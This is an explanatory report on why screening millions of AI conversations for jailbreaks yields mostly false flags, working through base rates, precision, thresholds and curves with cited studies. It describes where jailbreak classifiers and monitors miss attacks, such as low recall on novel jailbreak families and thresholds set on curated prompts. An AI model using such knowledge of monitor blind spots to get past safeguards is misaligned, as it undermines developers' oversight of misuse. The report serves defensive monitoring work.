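# Base-rate problems when screening millions of AI conversations for jailbreaks

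## What screening for jailbreaks involves

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to give help its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon or working malware. Companies that offer AI models to the public look for jailbreaks by running a classifier, a program that scores each conversation for how likely it is to contain one. Conversations with high scores go to a human reviewer or trigger an automatic response. A large service may handle millions of conversations a day, and only a very small share of them contain a successful jailbreak. This share is the base rate, and it strongly affects how useful the classifier's output is to reviewers.

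Before any screening, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, but this training leaves gaps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that many effective and widely known jailbreaks could get past the refusals of most models at the time, unless classifiers also guarded them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that every frontier model could still be jailbroken. The effort ranged from about ten minutes for most harmful content to five hours for biological misuse. By 2026, models differed more in how well they resisted jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI reported running the same attacks against four frontier models and finding hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two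 weakest and none in the two strongest. That result is encouraging, but the test covered only those attacks, so it doesn't prove that the two strongest models have no jailbreaks.

A classifier outside the model gives attackers another obstacle, and developers can retrain it far faster than the model itself. Anthropic said that creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes, with an hour or two more for evaluation and sometimes days for deployment. Screening also helps developers detect successful jailbreaks. Refusals are visible in the logs, but a successful jailbreak looks like any other answered request, so without screening developers would learn of it only if somebody reported it.

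Classifiers have vulnerabilities too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries from red-teamers (people who attack a system at its owner's invitation) against an older pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against a newer design, about half the rate. In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic accordingly describes classifiers as one layer alongside safety training, access controls and the monitoring of stored conversations.

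### Attempts, successes and novel techniques

People use the word "jailbreak" loosely, so a screen's error rates mean little until its builder distinguishes attempted jailbreaks from successful ones. An attempted jailbreak is any conversation in which a user tries to jailbreak the model, and a successful one is a conversation in which the attempt works. Even the parties involved may disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

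Jailbreaks are hard to screen for partly because they succeed to different degrees. A jailbreak may draw out an answer too vague or faulty to help anyone. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write grading criteria for each test question and grade the replies against them. They counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least half as high as a reply from a model without safeguards, and they called an attack high-risk if it produced harmful replies to more than five of eight questions. Jailbreaks also vary in breadth. Anthropic reserves the term "universal jailbreak" for a method that gets past a model's safeguards very broadly, and few attacks work that broadly. In a public challenge that the company described in 2025, 339 red-teamers got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them went on to answer all eight.

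There is no common standard yet for what counts as a successful jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted one that grades jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four components (capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery). According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments. For now, each developer has to define success itself, record the definition and apply it consistently, since every count of successful jailbreaks depends on it.

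A novel jailbreak is a successful jailbreak using a technique the developer has not yet recorded. A technique that has circulated on forums for months is still novel to a developer that has never logged it. A novel jailbreak need not be severe. Anthropic concluded that a new way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards unlocked only routine defensive work, but it still trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour, as it explained in its post on redeploying the model. From then on, the technique was known. Developers group jailbreaks that share a known technique into jailbreak families.

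### From conversation to action

The builder of a screen must choose which part of the conversation the classifier receives. Some classifiers take only the user's prompt, and others take only the model's reply. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these with an "exchange classifier", which takes the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless without the prompt. Other classifiers use the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) compared four of this type on twelve jailbreak families.

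The classifier gives each input a score, which is not necessarily a probability. If the score is useful only for ranking, a conversation scored 0.8 is more suspicious than one scored 0.6, but doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being a jailbreak.

To get from a ranking to a decision the developer sets a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a conversation. Tehabsim and colleagues write out a standard way to choose it. The developer collects a set of harmless prompts, C, and decides what fraction of harmless traffic, α, it is willing to flag by mistake. With s(x) for the score of prompt x, the threshold τ is then

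τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) for all x in C,

and the classifier flags any new prompt with s(x) > τ. If C holds 1,000 harmless prompts and α is 1%, the threshold falls at the point where about ten of the prompts score higher. The method keeps mistaken flags near 1% on live traffic only as long as live traffic resembles C.

A lower threshold catches more jailbreaks but also flags more harmless conversations. Anthropic openly accepted this tradeoff with Fable 5. The model's classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of mostly harmless requests that the company blocks out of caution. Anthropic made this band wider than for earlier models to be surer of catching harmful requests.

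The developer decides what happens after a classifier flags a conversation. Anthropic, for example, may add instructions that steer the reply, stop the reply, warn the account holder or close the account, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). A flag may also just put the conversation in a queue for human review, which is a much milder consequence for a user flagged by mistake.

### During the reply or afterwards

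Developers can run a classifier while the model is still answering. In the design of Cunningham and colleagues, the exchange classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then assesses the reply in batches of tokens (word fragments) as the model generates them. Screening at this point can prevent harm by cutting off a reply before the user has all of it. The classifier also has to be fast and use little enough compute to run on every conversation. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier set of classifiers added 23% to the compute required, which limited how widely Anthropic could use them.

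Screening stored conversations happens too late to stop a reply, but it can use larger and slower classifiers. Anthropic noted in its 2025 safeguards report that monitoring classifiers can therefore outperform real-time ones. Analysts can also look across conversations. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries for each account, which helps it find misuse that isn't apparent from any single exchange.

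Later screening can also cover conversations that earlier screening missed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that for eleven months the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic afterwards ran a model over the human side of those exchanges. This kind of screening can find jailbreak attempts, but checking whether they worked requires the model's replies.

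Some recent systems fall between the two arrangements. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each reply, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude returns a brief assessment of the conversation, covering whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessment marks conversations for later investigation but does not block them.

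Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of what the stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority cases. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier. They exclude harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, and the 78% can include potentially harmful requests that Claude refused. They therefore do not measure the share of successful jailbreaks that the system finds.

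### The four possible outcomes

Each screened conversation has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it contained a jailbreak and whether the classifier flagged it.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Successful jailbreak** | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
| **Any other conversation** | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

Four rates follow from counting the conversations in each cell.

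- Recall is the share of successful jailbreaks that the classifier flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). Tehabsim and colleagues, like many writers on security, call it the true-positive rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all other conversations that the classifier flags: false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives).
- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are successful jailbreaks: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
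- The base rate is the share of all screened conversations that are successful jailbreaks: (true positives + false negatives) ÷ all four cells together.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations and failed attempts that get flagged, which is different from the share of flags that are wrong. A reviewer who sees only flagged conversations cannot calculate this rate from them alone, because it also depends on how many harmless conversations and failed attempts were not flagged.

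Since "positive" means a successful jailbreak, an attempt that the model refused belongs in the lower row of the table, along with innocent chat. If the classifier flags it, the flag counts as a false positive, even though a reviewer may find it useful. Published evaluations often count differently. Tehabsim and colleagues, for instance, report the share of attack prompts that a classifier detects, whether or not the prompts would have worked. They chose this measure after checking the labels meant to mark harmful outcomes by hand and finding them unreliable. Recall figures from different evaluations may therefore measure different quantities, and anyone comparing them needs to know what each evaluator counted as a positive.

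### The example service

The numbers in the table are for an invented service, called "the example service" from here on. It handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are successful jailbreaks. Of those, 90 use techniques the developer has on record and 10 use novel ones. The developer's staff can read 500 flagged conversations a day, which is the review budget. All these figures, and the classifier's error rates below, are assumptions.

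The assumed base rate is 100 successful jailbreaks in 10 million conversations, or 1 in 100,000. A real developer does not know its base rate exactly, because every method of finding successful jailbreaks misses some. Published figures give at most a sense of scale. When Cunningham and colleagues tried their final system on live traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, or 1 conversation in 2,000. That rate covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it includes false alarms and failed attempts along with any successful jailbreaks, so it does not establish how common successful jailbreaks are. This report uses 1 in 100,000 because it is low enough to show the difficulty of screening for rare events and gives round numbers. Readers with another base rate in mind can scale the 100 up or down.

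The example service's first classifier uses a loose threshold, low enough to flag many harmless conversations in exchange for missing fewer jailbreaks. It flags 0.1% of everything that is not a successful jailbreak. This rate is within the range developers use. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set one of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations.

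The classifier also flags 90% of the successful jailbreaks that use known techniques and 40% of the novel ones. Some gap is plausible, since developers train classifiers on attacks they have seen. In a test that Anthropic reported in 2025, training on variations of earlier red-team attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. But the later attacks came from the same red-teaming exercise and were probably more familiar than a truly new technique would be. Anthropic also found that defences against one category of jailbreak can work against categories the classifier wasn't trained on, which is a reason to assume that recall on novel jailbreaks is well above zero. The 40% is still a guess, and a real classifier might do much better or much worse.

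On an average day, the classifier flags 81 of the 90 known-technique jailbreaks and 4 of the 10 novel ones, for 85 true positives and an overall recall of 85%. It misses 15 successful jailbreaks, 9 of a known kind and 6 novel. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 other conversations, or about 10,000 false positives. Precision is calculated from these and the 85 true positives.

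## Work out how many flags will be false

With 85 true positives and about 10,000 false positives a day, the example service's classifier has a precision of 85 ÷ 10,085, or 0.84%. A reviewer who opened flags at random would read about 119 for every successful jailbreak found.

The classifier is still useful, because successful jailbreaks are about 840 times as common among flagged conversations (1 in 119) as among all conversations (1 in 100,000). Most flags are false because the 0.1% false-positive rate applies to almost 100,000 other conversations for every successful jailbreak. The rarity of successful jailbreaks also makes the unflagged conversations look reassuring. Only 15 of those 9,989,915 are successful jailbreaks, or about 1 in 666,000, but 99.999% of conversations are not successful jailbreaks even without a classifier.

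Because nearly all flags are false positives, the daily number of flags is a poor guide to how many jailbreaks succeed. If successes doubled to 200 a day, the classifier would flag 85 more conversations, for a total of 10,170. Chance alone moves a count this size by about 100 on a typical day, so a developer who watched only the total would probably not notice the doubling.

### The precision formula

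The same result follows from the three rates without any counts. Write R for recall, F for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate. The share of all conversations that are successful jailbreaks and get a flag is R × b. The share that are something else and get a flag is F × (1 − b). Precision is the successful jailbreaks' part of the total:

precision = (R × b) ÷ (R × b + F × (1 − b))

For the example service, this is 0.0000085 ÷ (0.0000085 + 0.00099999), which is again 0.84%. The number of conversations cancels out, so a service with a tenth of the traffic and the same three rates would have a tenth of the false positives and the same precision.

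The formula is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) uses it to show that precision changes with the base rate while recall and the false-positive rate do not. Those two rates stay constant only if the mix of conversations within each group, jailbreaks and non-jailbreaks, stays the same. For example, recall can change if users adopt a new kind of jailbreak.

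When the base rate is far below the false-positive rate, the formula shortens to roughly R × b ÷ F, which a developer can use as a quick check. The example service's base rate is a hundredth of its false-positive rate, so its precision cannot be much above 1%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes this point about systems that flag people for investigation. It also describes the common mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, of taking a tiny false-positive rate as proof that a flagged person is probably guilty. The same mistake here would be to read a false-positive rate of 0.1% as meaning that 99.9% of flags are right.

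### The same calculation in odds

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. The formula becomes simpler in this form, because dividing the flagged successful jailbreaks by the flagged conversations of every other kind gives

odds that a flag is right = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (R ÷ F)

The prior odds, b ÷ (1 − b), are the odds that a conversation is a successful jailbreak before anyone has screened it. The likelihood ratio, R ÷ F, is how many times as often the classifier flags a successful jailbreak as any other conversation. The example service has prior odds of 1 to 99,999 and a likelihood ratio of 0.85 ÷ 0.001, or 850. Multiplying them gives odds of about 1 to 118 that a flagged conversation is a successful jailbreak, or about 1 flag in 119.

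The odds form separates what belongs to the service from what belongs to the classifier, and a developer can also run it backwards. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, does this for the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. To reach a target precision p, a classifier needs a likelihood ratio of at least

(p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − b) ÷ b)

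A precision of 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 99 at a base rate of 1%, and about 32 at 3%. Pollanen estimates that current court tools have likelihood ratios between 2 and 6. The example classifier's is 850, which would give it a precision of about 90% if 1 conversation in 100 were a successful jailbreak. If 1 in 100,000 were, a precision of 50% would require a likelihood ratio of 99,999, more than a hundred times the classifier's.

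The table applies the same rule to the example service, keeping recall at 85%.

| Target precision | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest false-positive rate | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,111 | 1 in 13,000 | 765 |
| 25% | 33,333 | 1 in 39,000 | 255 |
| 50% | 99,999 | 1 in 118,000 | 85 |
| 90% | 899,991 | 1 in 1,060,000 | 9 |

Rescaling the classifier's scores doesn't help to reach these targets. Developers often convert raw scores into probabilities, a step known as calibration. Pollanen proves that any conversion that keeps the scores in the same order also preserves the likelihood ratio at every threshold, because the same cases end up above the threshold. Calibration can still help reviewers, since one who saw "0.8%" beside a typical flag would have a better idea of what to expect than one who saw a raw score of 0.8.

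### Which error rate to improve

A developer can try to improve precision by raising recall or lowering the false-positive rate, but lowering the false-positive rate can help much more. Raising recall from 85% to 100% would multiply true positives by less than 1.2, while the false-positive rate could fall by a much larger factor.

| Change to the example service | True positives | False positives | Precision |
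|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 10,000 | 0.84% |
| Perfect recall | 100 | 10,000 | 0.99% |
| False-positive rate cut tenfold, to 0.01% | 85 | 1,000 | 7.8% |
| Both | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |

The tenfold cut assumes a better classifier, one that makes fewer false flags at the same recall. Raising the threshold on the existing classifier to get the same cut would lower recall too. If recall fell to 40%, the classifier would flag 40 successful jailbreaks and 1,000 other conversations. Precision would be 3.8%, more than four times what it was, but the service would miss 45 more successful jailbreaks every day. Precision doesn't count those misses, so a developer who judged the screen by precision alone would keep raising the threshold.

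The base rate affects precision as strongly as the false-positive rate does, although the developer doesn't set it directly. If a working jailbreak spread through online forums and successes rose to 1,000 a day, precision would climb to 7.8% with the same classifier and threshold. If better safety training cut successes to 10 a day, precision would drop to about 0.08%. So falling precision can mean that the classifier got worse or that the model became harder to jailbreak, and the developer needs other evidence to know which.

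### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone screened chatbot conversations. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) analyzed it for intrusion detection, in which software watches a computer system for break-ins. A fuller version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), compared the performance a detector would need with the published performance of real detectors.

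He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. The site's machines write 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

Axelsson then calculated what share of alarms would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detector that caught every intrusion, about 66% would be. Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% reduced the share only to about 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduced it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than to recognise intrusions, limits how well a detector performs.

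The 2% case produces only about 100 false alarms a day, because Axelsson treated each group of ten records as one event and the site has 100,000 events a day. One security officer might manage to check them all, but Axelsson expected that so many false alarms would teach the officer to ignore every alarm, including the two real ones. His evidence was indirect, because he knew of no experiments on security staff and relied on research into people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took this research to show that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false.

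The detectors Axelsson compared fell on both sides of his requirement. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close, including the best performer in an evaluation run for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Where a study gave a range, Axelsson used the figure most favourable to the detector, and he questioned how well the good results would hold up on real networks. In the DARPA evaluation, detection rates were much lower for attacks that were new to the detectors.

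The same arithmetic applies to chat traffic. The example service's assumed base rate is half of Axelsson's, and the false-positive rate again matters more than recall. The drop in detection on unfamiliar attacks is also a reason to expect lower recall on novel jailbreaks, although the DARPA figures cannot show how much lower.

Volume is one part of his scenario that fits less well. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, Axelsson's officer would see about one false alarm a day, while the example service would see 100, along with its 85 true positives. Precision would be a respectable 46%, but reviewing the flags would take a team, and growth in harmless use would add to the work even if jailbreaks stayed as rare as before.

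The unit that the detector judges also differs. Axelsson fixed it at ten records and admitted that he had skirted the question of how much data a detector needs. A conversation seems a more natural unit, but a classifier may score each exchange within it separately. Suppose a conversation has ten exchanges and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. If its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 1% of harmless conversations, and the example service would have 100,000 false positives a day instead of 10,000. Mistakes within one conversation probably cluster, which would make the increase smaller. Either way, a developer has to express the base rate, recall and false-positive rate in the same unit before putting them into the formula.

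Axelsson also counted attempted intrusions as positives. The example service's base rate includes only successful jailbreaks, and failed attempts may be far more common. Counting every attempt as a positive would raise the base rate, and so the precision, for the same flags. Finally, his alarms all go to a person. A flag on a chat can trigger a milder, automatic response, for which low precision may be acceptable.

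### Why ordinary test scores hide the problem

Developers usually test a classifier on a curated set of jailbreaks and harmless conversations, often in about equal numbers. On a test set of 1,000 successful jailbreaks and 1,000 other conversations, the example service's classifier would flag 850 of the jailbreaks and 1 of the others, so its precision would be 850 ÷ 851, or 99.9%. At the same threshold, its precision on the service's traffic is 0.84%.

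Accuracy, the share of all conversations that a classifier gets right, is also misleading. On the service's traffic, a program that never flagged anything would be wrong only about the 100 successful jailbreaks, so its accuracy would be 99.999%. The real classifier finds 85 of those jailbreaks, but its accuracy is only 99.90% because it makes 10,015 mistakes a day.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, illustrate the problem with two sets of 20 cases. One has 10 positives and 10 negatives, and the other has 5 positives and 15 negatives. A classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false-positive rate classifies 12 of the 20 cases correctly in both sets. But 6 of its 10 flags are correct in the balanced set, compared with 3 of 9 in the unbalanced set. Precision drops from 60% to 33%, while accuracy, recall and the false-positive rate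 stay the same.

Brabec and colleagues advise against building a test set with the same share of jailbreaks as real traffic. At 1 in 100,000, even a million test conversations would contain only about ten successful jailbreaks, too few to measure recall. The researchers recommend collecting enough positives and negatives to measure recall and the false-positive rate well, whatever the proportions, and then calculating precision for the real base rate. The false-positive rate has to reflect the service's own traffic, so measuring it takes some care.

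Developers rarely know the real base rate, so Brabec and colleagues also suggest plotting precision over a range of base rates. For the example classifier, precision would be about 0.08% if 1 conversation in a million were a successful jailbreak, 7.8% at 1 in 10,000, and 46% at 1 in 1,000. This range is more useful for planning a review team than a single figure from a test set.

The base rate can change which of two classifiers looks better. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is high only when both are high. Suppose a second classifier has a recall of only 60% but a false-positive rate of 0.01%. On a test set that is half jailbreaks, the example classifier has an F1 score of 0.92 and the second has 0.75. At the service's base rate, the example classifier's score falls to 0.02 and the second's to 0.10. Brabec and colleagues show the same reversal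 with other pairs of classifiers and warn that a researcher could pick the proportion of positives that favours a preferred method.

Published tests also use looser thresholds than would be practical for a large service. Tehabsim and colleagues tested their jailbreak detectors at a false-positive rate of 5%, to compare with earlier work, and at a stricter 1%. On the example service, a 1% rate would mean about 100,000 false positives a day. Even if a detector caught every jailbreak, only 1 flag in 1,000 would be correct.

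### ROC curves and precision–recall curves

All the figures so far are for a single threshold. Researchers compare classifiers across every threshold using one of two curves. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the precision–recall curve plots precision against recall.

The ROC curve does not depend on the base rate, because recall is calculated only from the positives and the false-positive rate only from the negatives. Results from test sets with different base rates can therefore be compared, but, as *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) points out, the curve alone does not show how often a flag will be right. The paper recommends the precision–recall curve over the ROC curve when a system's flags go straight to people with limited resources to process them, which describes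 a jailbreak review team well.

The precision–recall curve depends on the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier note that a classifier that flags at random has a precision equal to the base rate, so the plot's baseline changes from one data set to another. The baseline is 50% on a test set that is half positives, and it would be 0.001% on the example service. A precision–recall curve therefore means little unless the researcher also states the base rate.

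The shift is predictable. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) shows how to use the precision formula to convert a precision-recall curve from one proportion of positives to another. Williams trained a simple classifier on artificial data, drew its curve on a test set of 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, and used the formula to predict the curve for 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The prediction agreed well with the measured curve. A developer with a published ROC curve can use the same formula to predict precision at an assumed base rate, as long as the ROC curve has enough detail at very low false-positive rates.

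Classifier evaluations often lack detail at very low false-positive rates. On an ordinary ROC plot, every false-positive rate up to 0.1% falls in the first thousandth of the horizontal axis, which contains all the thresholds the example service could use. The usual summary, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), gives this region no special weight. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. A classifier that ranked 0.1% of harmless conversations above every jailbreak, and every jailbreak above the rest, would have an AUROC of 0.999. On the example service, reviewers working down from the highest score would still have to read 10,000 harmless conversations before reaching a jailbreak.

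McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is not always a better summary than AUROC when positives are rare. They found 424 papers claiming that it is, 167 of them without a citation. Their mathematical comparison shows that the two measures differ in how they weight ranking mistakes, not because positives are rare. Correcting any mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more when the mistake is among the highest scores.

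Whether AUPRC or AUROC is preferable depends on what the user will do with the scores. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses, as when chemists choose a few promising molecules for expensive tests. They recommend AUROC when misses are worse, as in early screening for cancer. Both concerns apply to a jailbreak screen, because reviewers can read only the top of the list but a missed jailbreak may be serious. McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPRC can favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. In a jailbreak screen, that might mean favouring progress on the language or subject where most known jailbreaks occur over progress on the others.

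Their objection applies only to the areas under the curves. A developer who knows roughly which threshold the service will use can compare classifiers near that threshold, without averaging over all of them.

### Precision measured at different base rates

Phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords, offer a tested example of how precision falls. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) collected phishing pages from reporting services and most of their harmless pages from real users' browsing. They then built test sets in which 0.05% to 24% of the pages were phishing, and measured precision on each set at the threshold that gave 90% recall.

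The four detectors tested were a simple linear model, a small neural network, a pretrained language model trained further on phishing, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received instructions but no special training.

| Share of pages that are phishing | Linear model | Small neural network | Further-trained language model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 89.6% | 90.5% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
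| 5% | 59.5% | 61.4% | 85.8% | 78.6% |
| 1% | 21.9% | 23.4% | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 15.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 8.9% | 3.9% |

When only the proportion of phishing pages in the test was lowered, the best detector went from almost all of its flags being correct to more than nine in ten being wrong. Precision fell further for all the other detectors. Most of the detectors had ROC areas close to 1.0 on the 24% set, so those scores did not predict the drop. Dalton and colleagues note that several earlier phishing studies tested on half-and-half sets, and they attribute most of the strong results in the field to unrealistically high base rates.

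These figures can also be used to check the formula. At 24% phishing, the best detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 0.7% of harmless pages. With that rate, the formula predicts a precision of 55% when phishing falls to 1%, and Dalton and colleagues measured 54.3%. At 0.05% phishing, the formula predicts about 6%, and they measured 8.9%. This gap may arise because the test sets with the lowest base rates held very few phishing pages and their results varied a lot. At the example service's base rate of 1 in 100,000, about 1 in 800 of the same detector's flags would be correct.

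Dalton and colleagues also reported average precision, which approximates the area under the precision–recall curve. At every base rate in the table, Gemini ranked last of the four detectors by average precision but second at 90% recall. A developer who needed to catch nine phishing pages in ten and chose by average precision would have passed over the second-best detector.

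## Measure the error rates on real traffic

The example service's false-positive rate of 0.1% is an assumption. A real developer has to measure the rate, usually by running the classifier on a collection of harmless prompts and counting the flags. The result depends heavily on which prompts are in the collection. Many public collections contain short, tidy instructions meant for training models, but real users paste in half-finished documents, switch languages, write crime fiction, and ask about drugs and malware for ordinary reasons.

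At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only the highest-scoring thousandth of harmless conversations crosses the threshold. A test set can resemble real traffic on average and still lack the unusual conversations that make up this thousandth. The developer would then measure a low false-positive rate in testing and see a much higher one in production.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how large this gap can be. Their four detectors use the protected model's internal activity in different ways:

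- MTK (short for manifold trajectory kinetics) follows a prompt through the model's layers and records whether it lies nearer to stored harmful examples or to stored harmless ones.
- GradSafe compares the adjustments that training on a prompt would make to the model with those that known unsafe prompts would cause.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the model's activity for 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts.

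They added a baseline, windowed perplexity, which uses only the text and flags passages to which a language model assigns low probability. They ran each of the five methods on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), for 20 combinations.

For each combination, Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts each from WildChat and ToxicChat, two collections of real users' messages. The table gives the lowest and highest share of ToxicChat prompts that each method flagged across the four models.

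| Method | Target | Lowest rate on ToxicChat | Highest rate on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 5% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Linear probe | 5% | 12.4% | 19.8% |
| GradSafe | 5% | 7.8% | 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 5% | 12.2% | 17.4% |

MTK's false-positive rate was 2.3 to 5.4 times its target. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations had false-positive rates above 5%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which caught fewer than 4% of the attacks at that threshold.

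A threshold set on only 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance. Chance could push the false-positive rate to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak markers changed little, so hidden jailbreak attempts were not inflating the count. Setting MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat gave a lower false-positive rate than setting it on Dolly, so the small sample was not the cause either. Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold that only 5% of Dolly prompts exceed is too low for real traffic.

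Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat worked better on the other dataset than thresholds set on Dolly did, but the match was not exact. Real conversations from another service are therefore better for setting thresholds than curated instructions, and a developer's own traffic should be better still.

If the example service's 0.1% false positive rate came from a curated set and the true rate were 2.3 to 5.4 times as high, as with MTK, the classifier would produce 23,000 to 54,000 false positives a day instead of 10,000. Precision would fall from 0.84% to between 0.16% and 0.37%. The multiples could be larger or smaller at such a strict threshold, since Tehabsim and colleagues tested nothing below 1%.

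### Recall after correcting the threshold

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rates back near their targets, but it also lowered recall. Depending on the model, the linear probe's average recall over the twelve jailbreak families was 77% to 95% with thresholds from Dolly and 40% to 71% with thresholds from ToxicChat. Much of the higher recall had come from flagging more benign prompts than the targets allowed.

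Recall fell much further when the researchers tightened the target from 5% to 1%. These are MTK's averages over the twelve families.

| Model | AUROC | Recall at a 5% target | Recall at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

The linear probe on Llama 3 had the highest average recall of the four internal detectors, 41.6% at a 1% false positive rate. A service with millions of conversations a day would need a false positive rate many times lower, and recall would presumably be lower still.

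Averages also hide attack families that a detector misses almost entirely. MTK on Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.918 for the SAA family but caught only 0.2% of it at the 5% false-positive target. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of SAA at an actual false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%, because most of the attacks scored just below the stricter threshold. The 500 SAA prompts all shared one underlying request, but recall on those models was about as low for another 850 prompts with different requests. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a recall under 20%.

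A developer who finds such a gap will want to add examples of the missed family. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with MTK, which compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmful and 800 harmless examples. They replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones resembling SAA and reset the threshold to 5%.

| Model | Recall on SAA, before → after | Average recall on the other eleven families, before → after |
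|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

Recall on SAA rose on three of the models, but recall on the other families fell on every model. As a control, the researchers swapped in 200 ordinary harmful examples instead. On Llama 2 this lowered recall on the other families just as much, so the drop there was not specific to the SAA examples. On the other three models the SAA examples did more damage than the control, and on Mistral they ruined the detector. Classifiers that don't rely on a bank of examples may handle new examples better, but anyone who updates a classifier for one family should retest it on all of them.

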